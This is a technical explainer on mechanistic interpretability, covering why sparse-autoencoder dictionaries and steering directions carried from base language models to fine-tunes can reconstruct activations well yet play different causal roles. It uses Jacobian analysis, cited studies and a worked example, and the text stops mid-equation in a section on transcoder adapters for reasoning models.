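# Why a direction or dictionary can fit a new language model well and still play a different causal role there

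## What it means for a direction to fit a new model and to do the same job there

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and much of the research tries to work out what patterns in these activations represent. Such a pattern is called a direction. For example, one direction may correspond to French text and another to requests that the model will refuse.

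Finding directions can take a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3 to produce a public set of more than 400 dictionaries of directions for Google's Gemma 2 models. Developers keep making new models by training existing ones further, and repeating the search for each would take a lot more compute. Researchers therefore often take a direction or a whole dictionary from one model (the source) and apply it to another (the target). This visibly fails when the direction no longer matches anything in the target's activations, but it can also fail when the match is excellent, because the target's later layers may use the direction differently.

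### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. The layers communicate through the residual stream, which does no processing itself.

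A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Both read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

The simplest way to get a direction is a difference of means. A researcher collects prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, records the residual stream at one layer for each prompt, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector $\hat v$. The dot product $\hat v \cdot x$ measures how much of the direction an activation $x$ contains.

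If a neuron in a later layer has input weights $w$, adding an amount $\alpha$ of the direction to the stream changes the neuron's input by $\alpha\,(w \cdot \hat v)$, ignoring the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer. The neuron responds strongly when $w \cdot \hat v$ is large, and removing the direction from the stream doesn't change the neuron's input when $w \cdot \hat v$ is zero. Readout weights are these input weights in later heads, neurons and the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one and call the product "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote.

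We therefore can't infer what a direction does in a model from the inputs that activate it. The activation along a direction might grow on every request for medical advice, which depends on the inputs and the earlier layers. Whether the model then adds a disclaimer, switches to a more formal vocabulary or does nothing in particular depends on the readout weights, so we can't determine it by collecting prompts on which the activation is large.

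### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of means requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activations, with no labels, by trying to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, it has an encoder and a decoder:

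$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers $f(x)$, nearly all of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. In a TopK SAE, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. In a JumpReLU SAE, it zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the corresponding column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction, and adds up the products to get the reconstruction $\hat x$. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its encoder weights, activation and decoder direction. The dictionary has many more latents than the stream has dimensions, based on the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions and can do so because few concepts are present at once.

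SAE training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the number or size of active latents. A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to $\hat x$. The standard objective has no term for the later layers, so an SAE can learn these weights and this direction without any information about which heads or neurons read the direction.

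### Carrying a direction over

A base model is a language model after its first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training of the same weights for a specific purpose. Models with "Instruct", "Chat" or "IT" (instruction-tuned) in their names are base models that developers have fine-tuned to hold a conversation and follow requests.

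Researchers usually copy a direction or dictionary unchanged from a base model to its fine-tune. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model using ordinary pre-training documents, then applied it to chat conversations in post-trained versions of the model. Copying makes sense here because the fine-tune starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its coordinates. If two models began from different random weights, copying doesn't make sense, because the same list of numbers may represent unrelated things in each. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a model's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. For such pairs, and for models whose streams differ in width, researchers first fit a linear map (usually with a constant offset)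 from one stream to the other and pass the direction through it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did this with SAE weights.

### Measuring the fit

Geometric fidelity is how closely the transferred object matches the target model's activations. For two vectors the usual measure is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by their lengths:

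$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.6 is far from chance, even though it would look poor as a correlation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent responses in language models, used the cosine to check how stable a direction was. Difference-of-means directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. For directions from a regularised regression, the cosine was only 0.29, although they separated held-out examples about as well. Evidently, two directions can classify examples about equally well while pointing in rather different directions.

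For a dictionary the usual measure is explained variance, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation. A dictionary that only matches this guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A dictionary applied to a model it did not come from can do worse than the guess, which gives a negative score.

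### Measuring the causal role

The causal role of a direction is what changes in later components and in the output when someone raises, lowers or removes it. One has to intervene to find out. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha \hat v$. Ablation subtracts whatever amount of the direction is present:

$$x \leftarrow x - \hat v\,(\hat v \cdot x)$$

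*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) follows earlier work by Arditi and colleagues in applying this formula at every token position and in every layer, so that no later component can restore the direction. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Any sufficiently disruptive intervention will change what a model writes, so these tests need a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction altered 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but left the behaviour under study in place. Ablating the fitted direction changed every completion and removed most of the derailed responses, but 9 remained in one half and 5 in the other, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it. A transferred direction keeps its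 causal role only if such interventions change the same later components and the same outputs in the target model as in the source model, by similar amounts.

Researchers who transfer whole SAEs mostly use a cruder test, the splice. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and record how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Lieberum and colleagues use the rise in loss as their main measure because, they argue, unexplained variance doesn't account for the causal effect of an error. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two measures. A splice is a causal intervention, but it intervenes on all the latents at once.

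### Base-model dictionaries in fine-tuned models

In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tried the splice across models. They trained two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, one on a middle layer of the base model Mistral-7B and the other on the same layer of Mistral-7B Instruct. They then ran the base model's SAE in the Instruct model on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents. They did the same with two pairs of smaller models. For all three pairs, they first filtered out unusually large activations.

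| Target model | SAE from | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | the same model | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | the base model | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | the same model | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | the base model | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | the same model | 79.1% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | the base model | −1499% | 6.99 |

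The Mistral dictionary transferred well to the Instruct model. It explained about seven points less of the variance there than the 68.1% it had explained in the base model, and it added no more to the loss than the 0.12 it had added in the base model. People often report this kind of result as the share of the loss recovered, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{orig} - H_0)$, where $H_{orig}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_0$ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. For Mistral Instruct, $H_{orig}$ was 1.70, $H^*$ was 1.80 and $H_0$ was 10.37, which gives 98.85%. This percentage makes the dictionary look better than it is because setting the whole stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, as Kissane and colleagues conceded.

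In the Qwen rows, the base model's SAE fitted the chat model's activations much worse than the chat model's own SAE did, yet it damaged the loss less. On answers that the chat model had generated itself, the chat model's own SAE did less damage, as expected (0.69 against 0.58). So even the two summary scores can rank the same two dictionaries differently.

The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the squared error was about sixteen times that of guessing the average. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference in weights between the base and chat versions. The problem does not seem to be common to the Gemma family, since Lieberum and colleagues found that base SAEs spliced into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model. The base SAEs again did less well on explained variance than on loss. Lieberum and colleagues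 guessed that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones, which reduce the variance the dictionary explains but matter little for predicting the next token.

Taras Kutsyk and colleagues then tested models fine-tuned for narrower purposes and found a similar split. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to those of the base model. The base SAE still worked on it, with explained variance falling from 0.68 to 0.58 and added loss rising from 0.15 to 0.16. For a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the average cosine similarity was 0.67, explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, and added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21. The Gemma model had been instruction-tuned before the Python training, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated it from the base model.

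How well an SAE transfers also depends on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base SAE and the tuned model's own SAE behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned model's own SAE did. Kissane and colleagues had looked only at middle layers.

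### How far these scores reach

Filtering out large activations has a surprisingly big effect on the results. In Mistral Instruct, these outliers made up about 0.2% of activations, nearly all of them at line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Leaving them in cut the base SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, but only raised the added loss from 0.10 to 0.14. The SAE was originally trained on 800 million tokens, and retraining it on 5 million tokens from the Instruct model brought explained variance back to 65.4%.

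Outliers can also inflate the explained variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs in the models they were trained on, where the dictionary has learned to reconstruct the outliers. In the middle layers of their ten models, 70 to 99.9% of all variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the ordinary score understates the error on everything else by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the remainder unexplained, so the score understated that error by a factor of roughly 890. Dropping the first token position fixes this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share falls from 97% to 3%, but barely helps in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share is still 99.7%. An explained variance figure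 therefore means little without knowing how the outliers were treated.

If both scores are good, the old dictionary can rebuild most of the variation in the target's activations, and the target's later layers can use the rebuilt version to predict ordinary text reasonably well. Kissane and colleagues read their results as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar, though a study in the 2026 Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, has since proposed "feature drift" as an alternative explanation of why SAEs transfer. Kissane and colleagues also asked why, if the streams are so similar, chat models refuse requests that base models do not.

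The scores can't show whether a single latent does the same job in both models, because they average over tokens and sum over latents. Suppose a latent is active on one token in ten thousand, and getting it wrong adds 5 to the loss each time, which is a serious error. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005, while the gap between the two Mistral dictionaries is 0.02. A latent for some rare and dangerous kind of request could therefore change its job entirely without a noticeable change in the scores. The comparison is weaker still if the dictionary was poor to begin with. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) concludes that an SAE transfers from Gemma 2 2B to its chat version because it added 0.8631 to the loss of the first and 0.8860 to the loss of the second. These figures are close to each other, but both are several times the Mistral ones, and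 an SAE that adds so much loss in both models is weak evidence about any single latent in either.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies as uneven as those in real models. All four types of SAE they trained explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%. On real models, dictionaries with components held at or near random values explained almost as much variance as fully trained ones (79% against 85%). Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is more useful in practice, either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction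 error than those for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

Kutsyk and colleagues also sampled about 1,000 individual latents per model and correlated each latent's activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned one. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, where about a tenth of the latents still scored above 0.8. These correlations measure only what the latents respond to, and a low value is ambiguous because, as Kutsyk noted in a comment, a feature that seems lost under one shared SAE may only have changed direction. To compare the latents' effects on the output, they measured how strongly each decoder direction pushes each possible next token through the output matrix, and found a similarity of 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.95 even for Gemma. They soon added that, since they had put the same direction through both output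 matrices, the high numbers mainly showed that fine-tuning had barely altered the output matrix. The comparison also left out every attention head and neuron between the dictionary and the output, and in Mistral the dictionary sat at layer 8 of 32.

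## Why a good fit leaves the direction's use undetermined

Researchers can compute explained variance and cosine similarity without using the weights of later layers. If a developer fine-tunes a model but freezes every layer up to the tenth, the activations at that depth stay the same on every text. The base model's dictionary therefore explains exactly as much variance as before, and a difference-of-means direction computed from the same texts has a cosine of exactly 1 with the base model's direction. But the later layers may have learned to use that direction differently.

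### From a direction to its effect

Let $F$ be the function that the remaining layers compute from an activation $x$. Its output could be the scores of all possible next tokens or the input to a single later neuron. $F$ is complicated, but a small step along a direction $d$ changes its output almost linearly:

$$F(x + \alpha d) \approx F(x) + \alpha\, J d$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers at $x$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with coordinate $j$ of the activation. If only one linear layer followed, $J$ would be the matrix of readout weights. In a transformer, $J$ combines the effects of every later head, neuron and normalisation step, and it varies with the input.

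To first order, then, steering by $\alpha d$ changes the output by $\alpha J d$. Ablating a unit direction $d$ changes it by $-(d \cdot x)\,J d$. If two models share $x$ and $d$ but have different Jacobians, the same intervention has different effects in each, and we can't learn anything about the difference from $x$ and $d$. (The approximation can also fail for larger steps, especially ones that cross a threshold, which is a separate way for the causal role to change.)

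Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give another reason to look at the product $Jd$ instead of $d$ alone. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace the activations $x$ at a layer with $Mx$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the later layers without changing what the model computes, as with the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe. The direction becomes $Md$ and the Jacobian becomes $JM^{-1}$, so their product stays the same, but the relative lengths of directions and the angles between them change unless $M$ only rotates and rescales. Cosine similarity therefore depends partly on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's output.

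The same reasoning applies to reconstruction errors. Let $e = x - \hat x$ be what the dictionary misses. If we put $\hat x$ in place of $x$, the output changes by about $-Je$, so the squared output error is

$$\|F(x) - F(\hat x)\|^2 \approx \|Je\|^2 = e^\top J^\top J\, e$$

Explained variance uses $e^\top e$ instead, which weights errors equally in every direction. The matrix $J^\top J$ gives more weight to errors in directions that strongly affect the later layers and almost none to errors in directions that barely affect them. A small error in a direction with a strong effect can therefore change the later layers' output more than a large error in a direction with little effect.

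### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the later layers compute the output as the dot product of the activation with a readout vector. The source and target models both have the activation $x = (3, 1)$. A dictionary reconstructs it as $\hat x = (3, 0.8)$, and one of its directions is $d = (1, 0)$. The squared error is 0.04 and the squared norm of $x$ is 10, so in both models the dictionary misses only 0.4% of the squared norm.

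| | Source, readout (1, 0) | Target, readout (0.1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output from $x$ | 3 | 5.3 |
| Output from $\hat x$ | 3 | 4.3 |
| Change from adding $2d$ | +2 | +0.2 |

In the source model, the reconstruction works as well as the original. In the target model, it lowers the output by 19%. This is because the whole error lies along the second axis, where the target's readout weight is 5. An error of $(2, 0)$ would have a hundred times the squared length but would change the target's output by only 0.2, a fifth as much.

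Steering fails for a different reason. Moving along $d$ changes the source's output substantially but barely changes the target's, which depends mostly on the second axis. The two failures needn't occur together. If the target's readout were $(0.1, 0)$, its output would be 0.3 both before and after the replacement, so the dictionary would pass a splice test perfectly, but adding $2d$ would still have only a tenth of the effect it has in the source. A test that runs the later layers can therefore miss a change in what a direction does if it measures only the damage from the reconstruction error.

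### How uneven the weighting is in real models

A gap between readout weights of 0.1 and 5 is convenient for an example, but the argument would have little practical importance if real models read all directions about equally. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, found that they do not. They measured output changes by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation, they derive

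$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top H J\,\delta$$

Here $J$ runs from the intermediate layer to the final one, and $H$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the final vector. $H$ is the covariance of the rows of the output matrix, with each row weighted by the current probability of its token. Usually only a few tokens are plausible, so most of $H$ lies in a few directions. Wang and colleagues could compute the full matrix $J^\top H J$ for GPT-2 Small, and it was far from uniform.

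They then tested whether this unevenness matters for steering by changing verb forms in three models, for example from "run" to "runs", and measuring how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens moved. One version of their method used the matrix above to choose the step, and another weighted all directions equally. For the same change in verb form, the second version disturbed unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. Results varied a lot between cases, and in Llama the second version did better about 30% of the time.

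Later layers don't always read mostly the directions along which activations vary most, so explained variance can be a poor stand-in for output error. The large outliers from the previous section are an example. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal most increased the loss, in four models where one direction held 93 to 99.9% of the variance. They compared removing each latent's full contribution with removing only the part perpendicular to the dominant direction. Removing the perpendicular part alone caused 88 to 100% of the damage. They think that several latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction and that their perpendicular parts normally cancel, so removing one latent leaves the others unbalanced. The model still uses the dominant direction to steer attention, but the result shows that errors in a small remainder of the variance can do serious damage.

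*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) applied the same causal test to 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. All 15 did better than a random direction of equal length, but some did much better than others, and how well they reconstructed activations didn't predict which ones would do well.

Researchers who compress models want to discard whatever affects the output least, so they have a practical reason to weight activations by importance. *IMPACT* (2025) does this before choosing which directions to keep. The best directions are then the leading eigenvectors of an importance-weighted covariance matrix, whereas ordinary principal component analysis uses the unweighted matrix.

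### SAE errors against random errors

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) recounts earlier findings that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This puzzled researchers, and some described the errors as pathological. If SAEs systematically damaged whatever most affected the model's output, low reconstruction error would mean very little even in the model the SAE was trained on.

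Lee and Heimersheim argued that the random directions were the wrong comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its activations vary far more along some directions than others. A uniformly random error spreads over all 768 dimensions. On average, its squared effect on the output is its squared length times the average eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, which is low if the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions. An SAE error is more likely to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

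Lee and Heimersheim therefore built more realistic random errors. For one baseline, they generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. For the other, they used the difference between two real activations. An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline had moved the original activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction by itself made the effect larger, so they left the original activation out of both baselines.

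On about 2 million tokens, the realistic errors changed the output much more than uniformly random errors of the same length, and usually by about as much as the SAE errors did. At layer 6, the effects were nearly the same for SAEs of various sparsities. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim had no explanation for this. Their result removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological. It also supports the Jacobian argument, because within a single model, errors of equal length had very different effects depending on their direction.

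SAE errors, however, are partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. It also reports that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly. If a target model relies on something that the transferred dictionary regularly misses, we should therefore expect the dictionary to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of text.

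End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. They minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a high reconstruction error and a low KL divergence, so the outputs can stay nearly the same even when the fit is poor. But steering with end-to-end latents didn't affect the output more than steering with those of ordinary SAEs. At similar sparsity, the latents of the plain end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect of the three types tested. The training signal also passes through the source model's later layers, so a low KL divergence in that model doesn't guarantee a low one in a target model with a different Jacobian.

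### What trained networks are free to vary

The readout weights in the worked example were arbitrary, and training might leave much less choice. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much choice remains in a two-layer linear network:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$$

The first matrix produces the hidden activation $h = W_1 x$, and the second, $W_2$, turns it into the output, so $W_2$ is both the readout and the Jacobian of the output with respect to $h$. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of matrices that achieves the lowest possible training error, whatever the training method.

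There are many such pairs. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged. The hidden activations rotate and stretch, and the readout reverses this change. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any of the network's outputs on them. The same function can therefore have very different representations. For transferred directions, the relevant case is the opposite one, where changing only $W_2$ changes the function but leaves every hidden activation the same.

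Even if the outputs must also stay the same, $W_2$ can still be partly undetermined. Let $H$ be the matrix of all hidden activations on the training data. If two networks have the same $H$ and the same training outputs, their readouts must agree on every direction that the activations in $H$ occupy. The general solution leaves $W_2$ arbitrary on the remaining directions, so steering along one of those could have any effect. Language models probably have few directions that activations never occupy, but they may have many along which activations hardly vary, and there the training outputs would constrain the readout only weakly. A fine-tuned model is meant to give different outputs from its base model, so its readout can also differ along directions that activations often occupy.

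Braun and colleagues also tested a common way of comparing networks: predicting one network's hidden activations from the other's by linear regression. The fit was only slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones. The fit depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had found. High explained variance from a linear map between two models therefore may not mean that the models work alike.

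Some training pressures do restrict the choice. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With noise variances suitably scaled, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $X$ holds their inputs. The hidden activations multiply any noise in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any noise in $W_1$, so a robust network needs both to be small. It can't shrink its activations and make up for this with a very large readout. The solutions that minimise this loss have the same hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection, and the similarities between those activations reflect the structure of the task.

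This restricts the representation but doesn't fully tie it to the function. In the formula for these solutions, the similarities between hidden activations depend on the similarities between the targets for different inputs, not on the targets themselves. Suppose one network must output A for one group of inputs and B for another, and a second network must do the reverse. The targets have the same similarities in both cases, so the two networks can be equally robust to weight noise and have identical hidden activations, yet give opposite answers.

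Braun and colleagues tested whether this carries over to nonlinear networks by training networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They could again rearrange the hidden activations drastically, this time into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserved the network's input-output function exactly, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Such neurons can respond clearly to a property of the input without affecting the output. The performance of networks altered in this way fell faster when noise was added to the weights, as the linear theory predicts.

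These results describe which solutions exist, and training may reach only some of them. Braun and colleagues note that their results fit the view that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Real language models seem to use much less freedom than the algebra allows. Murphy and Brostow studied 23 base models from five families. For each of 1,456 common words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word, using a Jacobian averaged over many contexts. For each pair of models, they then compared how these directions are arranged relative to one another. Their score is 0 on average for unrelated arrangements and 1 for arrangements of the same shape.

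Across models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The models' output matrices alone gave 0.64, so part of the agreement comes from the last step of the computation. These models had started from different random weights, and one would expect a fine-tune to agree with its own base model more closely still. I would therefore be

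 surprised if ordinary fine-tuning scrambled the readouts for common words. But an averaged Jacobian, like an average loss, can hide a change that matters only in a few contexts.

### What usable-information theory guarantees

Two published claims about similar representations appear to contradict each other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that is a deterministic function of the input. The worked example shows that this guarantee does not cover how a model uses its activations.

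The guarantee depends on what they mean by functional similarity. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ when

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0$$

The definition means that someone who already has one representation learns nothing more about the correct answer from the other. Almudévar and Ortega say that two arbitrary output heads need not give the same predictions, though they would if both were perfect and extracted all the available information. The definition therefore concerns what the best possible decoder could extract. The two models in the worked example satisfy it trivially because they have the same activations, so a decoder trained on either would do equally well, but their own fixed readouts still give 3 and 5.3.

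A second version of the theory comes closer to the problem because it uses a model's own fixed head. A "stitcher" maps one model's activations to the other's, and the measure is how much the second model's loss rises when its head receives the stitched activations instead of its own. With a perfect stitcher, the loss doesn't rise. But this compares one head on two sets of activations, much as a splice test does. Whether a direction has the same causal role in both models depends on whether their heads respond to it in the same way, and the theorem doesn't compare the heads.

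The guarantee also requires a lossless map between the representations. In the worked example, an error of 0.4% lowered the target's output by 19%. But Almudévar and Ortega found that close matches usually work well in practice. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, the chance that a stitched model kept over 95% of its normal accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. However, accuracy reflects only changes in the top prediction, and they tested no transformers.

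The theory does support one common use of transferred directions, which is detection. A detector for dangerous requests trained on the source model's activations will also work on the target if the target's activations are the same, because the researcher supplies the decoder. Steering and ablation instead depend on the target's own decoder. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two models' outputs differ, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. A researcher who finds matching activations in the middle of two models can therefore compare the later layers to find where they begin to diverge.

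## Changed readout weights after fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight a little, so later components will probably respond at least slightly differently to a direction from the base model. Adding a unit direction $\hat v$ to the stream changes a neuron's input by $w\cdot\hat v = \|w\|\cos\theta$, where $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\hat v$. If fine-tuning changes the length of $w$ without turning it, the neuron's response to every direction grows or shrinks by the same factor. If $w$ turns, the response to $\hat v$ can change a lot while the responses to most other directions stay about the same. The response can also change sign, so that adding $\hat v$ inhibits a neuron it used to excite.

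A neuron that barely responded to a direction $\hat v$ can start responding to it after a change in its weights that is easy to overlook. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, weights of length 1 with no particular relation to $\hat v$ typically have a dot product with it of about 0.016, positive or negative. Suppose it is positive and fine-tuning adds $0.1\hat v$ to the weights. The neuron now responds to the direction over seven times as strongly, but the new weights have a cosine of 0.995 with the old ones, so comparing them would suggest that almost nothing had changed. Subtracting $0.03\hat v$ instead would reverse the sign of the response and leave the cosine above 0.999.

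Attention heads have more ways to change because they read the stream through several matrices. Two of these determine which positions a head attends to, and a third determines what it copies from them. Fine-tuning could make a head attend more to positions where a direction is present without changing what the head copies. Changes to the weights a component uses to write to the stream also matter. If a neuron reads a direction as before but writes something new, raising the direction has a new effect on the output. Swapping a whole MLP between models can't show whether the change was in what the neuron reads or in what it writes.

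A changed response may come from changed activations rather than changed weights. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) followed a model through fine-tuning on four tasks and found that its activations always kept a cosine similarity above 0.960 with the original ones. But when these activations were passed through an SAE from the pretrained model, the cosine similarity between the latents' activations fell as low as 0.557. The SAE encoder's weights never changed, so small changes in the model's activations were enough to change the encoder's output. Showing that the later components themselves have changed requires examining their weights or connections, or swapping components between the two models.

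### Swapping the MLPs of a reasoning model

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports such a swap on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from its larger reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often interrupt themselves with words like "Wait".

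Hu and colleagues first built a hybrid with the base model's MLPs and everything else, including attention, from the reasoning model. The hybrid almost never hesitated, which suggests that the changes to attention were not enough to cause hesitation. Its responses averaged about 1,200 tokens across four benchmarks, while the reasoning model's ranged from about 4,000 to 13,000 depending on the benchmark. The hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's in 28.5% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the base model.

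The hybrid may fail to hesitate simply because it is broken, since no one trained its parts to work together. There is some support for this explanation, as 31.6% of its responses degenerated into repetition, against 0.2% for the reasoning model, and Hu and colleagues measured length only up to where the repetition began. They tried to repair the hybrid by refitting its normalisation weights on a million tokens, but average accuracy rose only from 29.4% to 29.9%, and the responses stayed as short as before. Their next addition to the hybrid provides better evidence against this explanation.

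A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts what an MLP will write to the stream instead of rebuilding the MLP's input. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders to learn only the difference between the two models' MLPs. At layer $\ell$, the adapter computes

$$T^\ell(x) = W_{dec}^\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\,x + b_{enc}^\ell) + b_{dec}^\ell$$

and training adjusts it so that

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}^\ell(x) + T^\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{target}^\ell(x)$$

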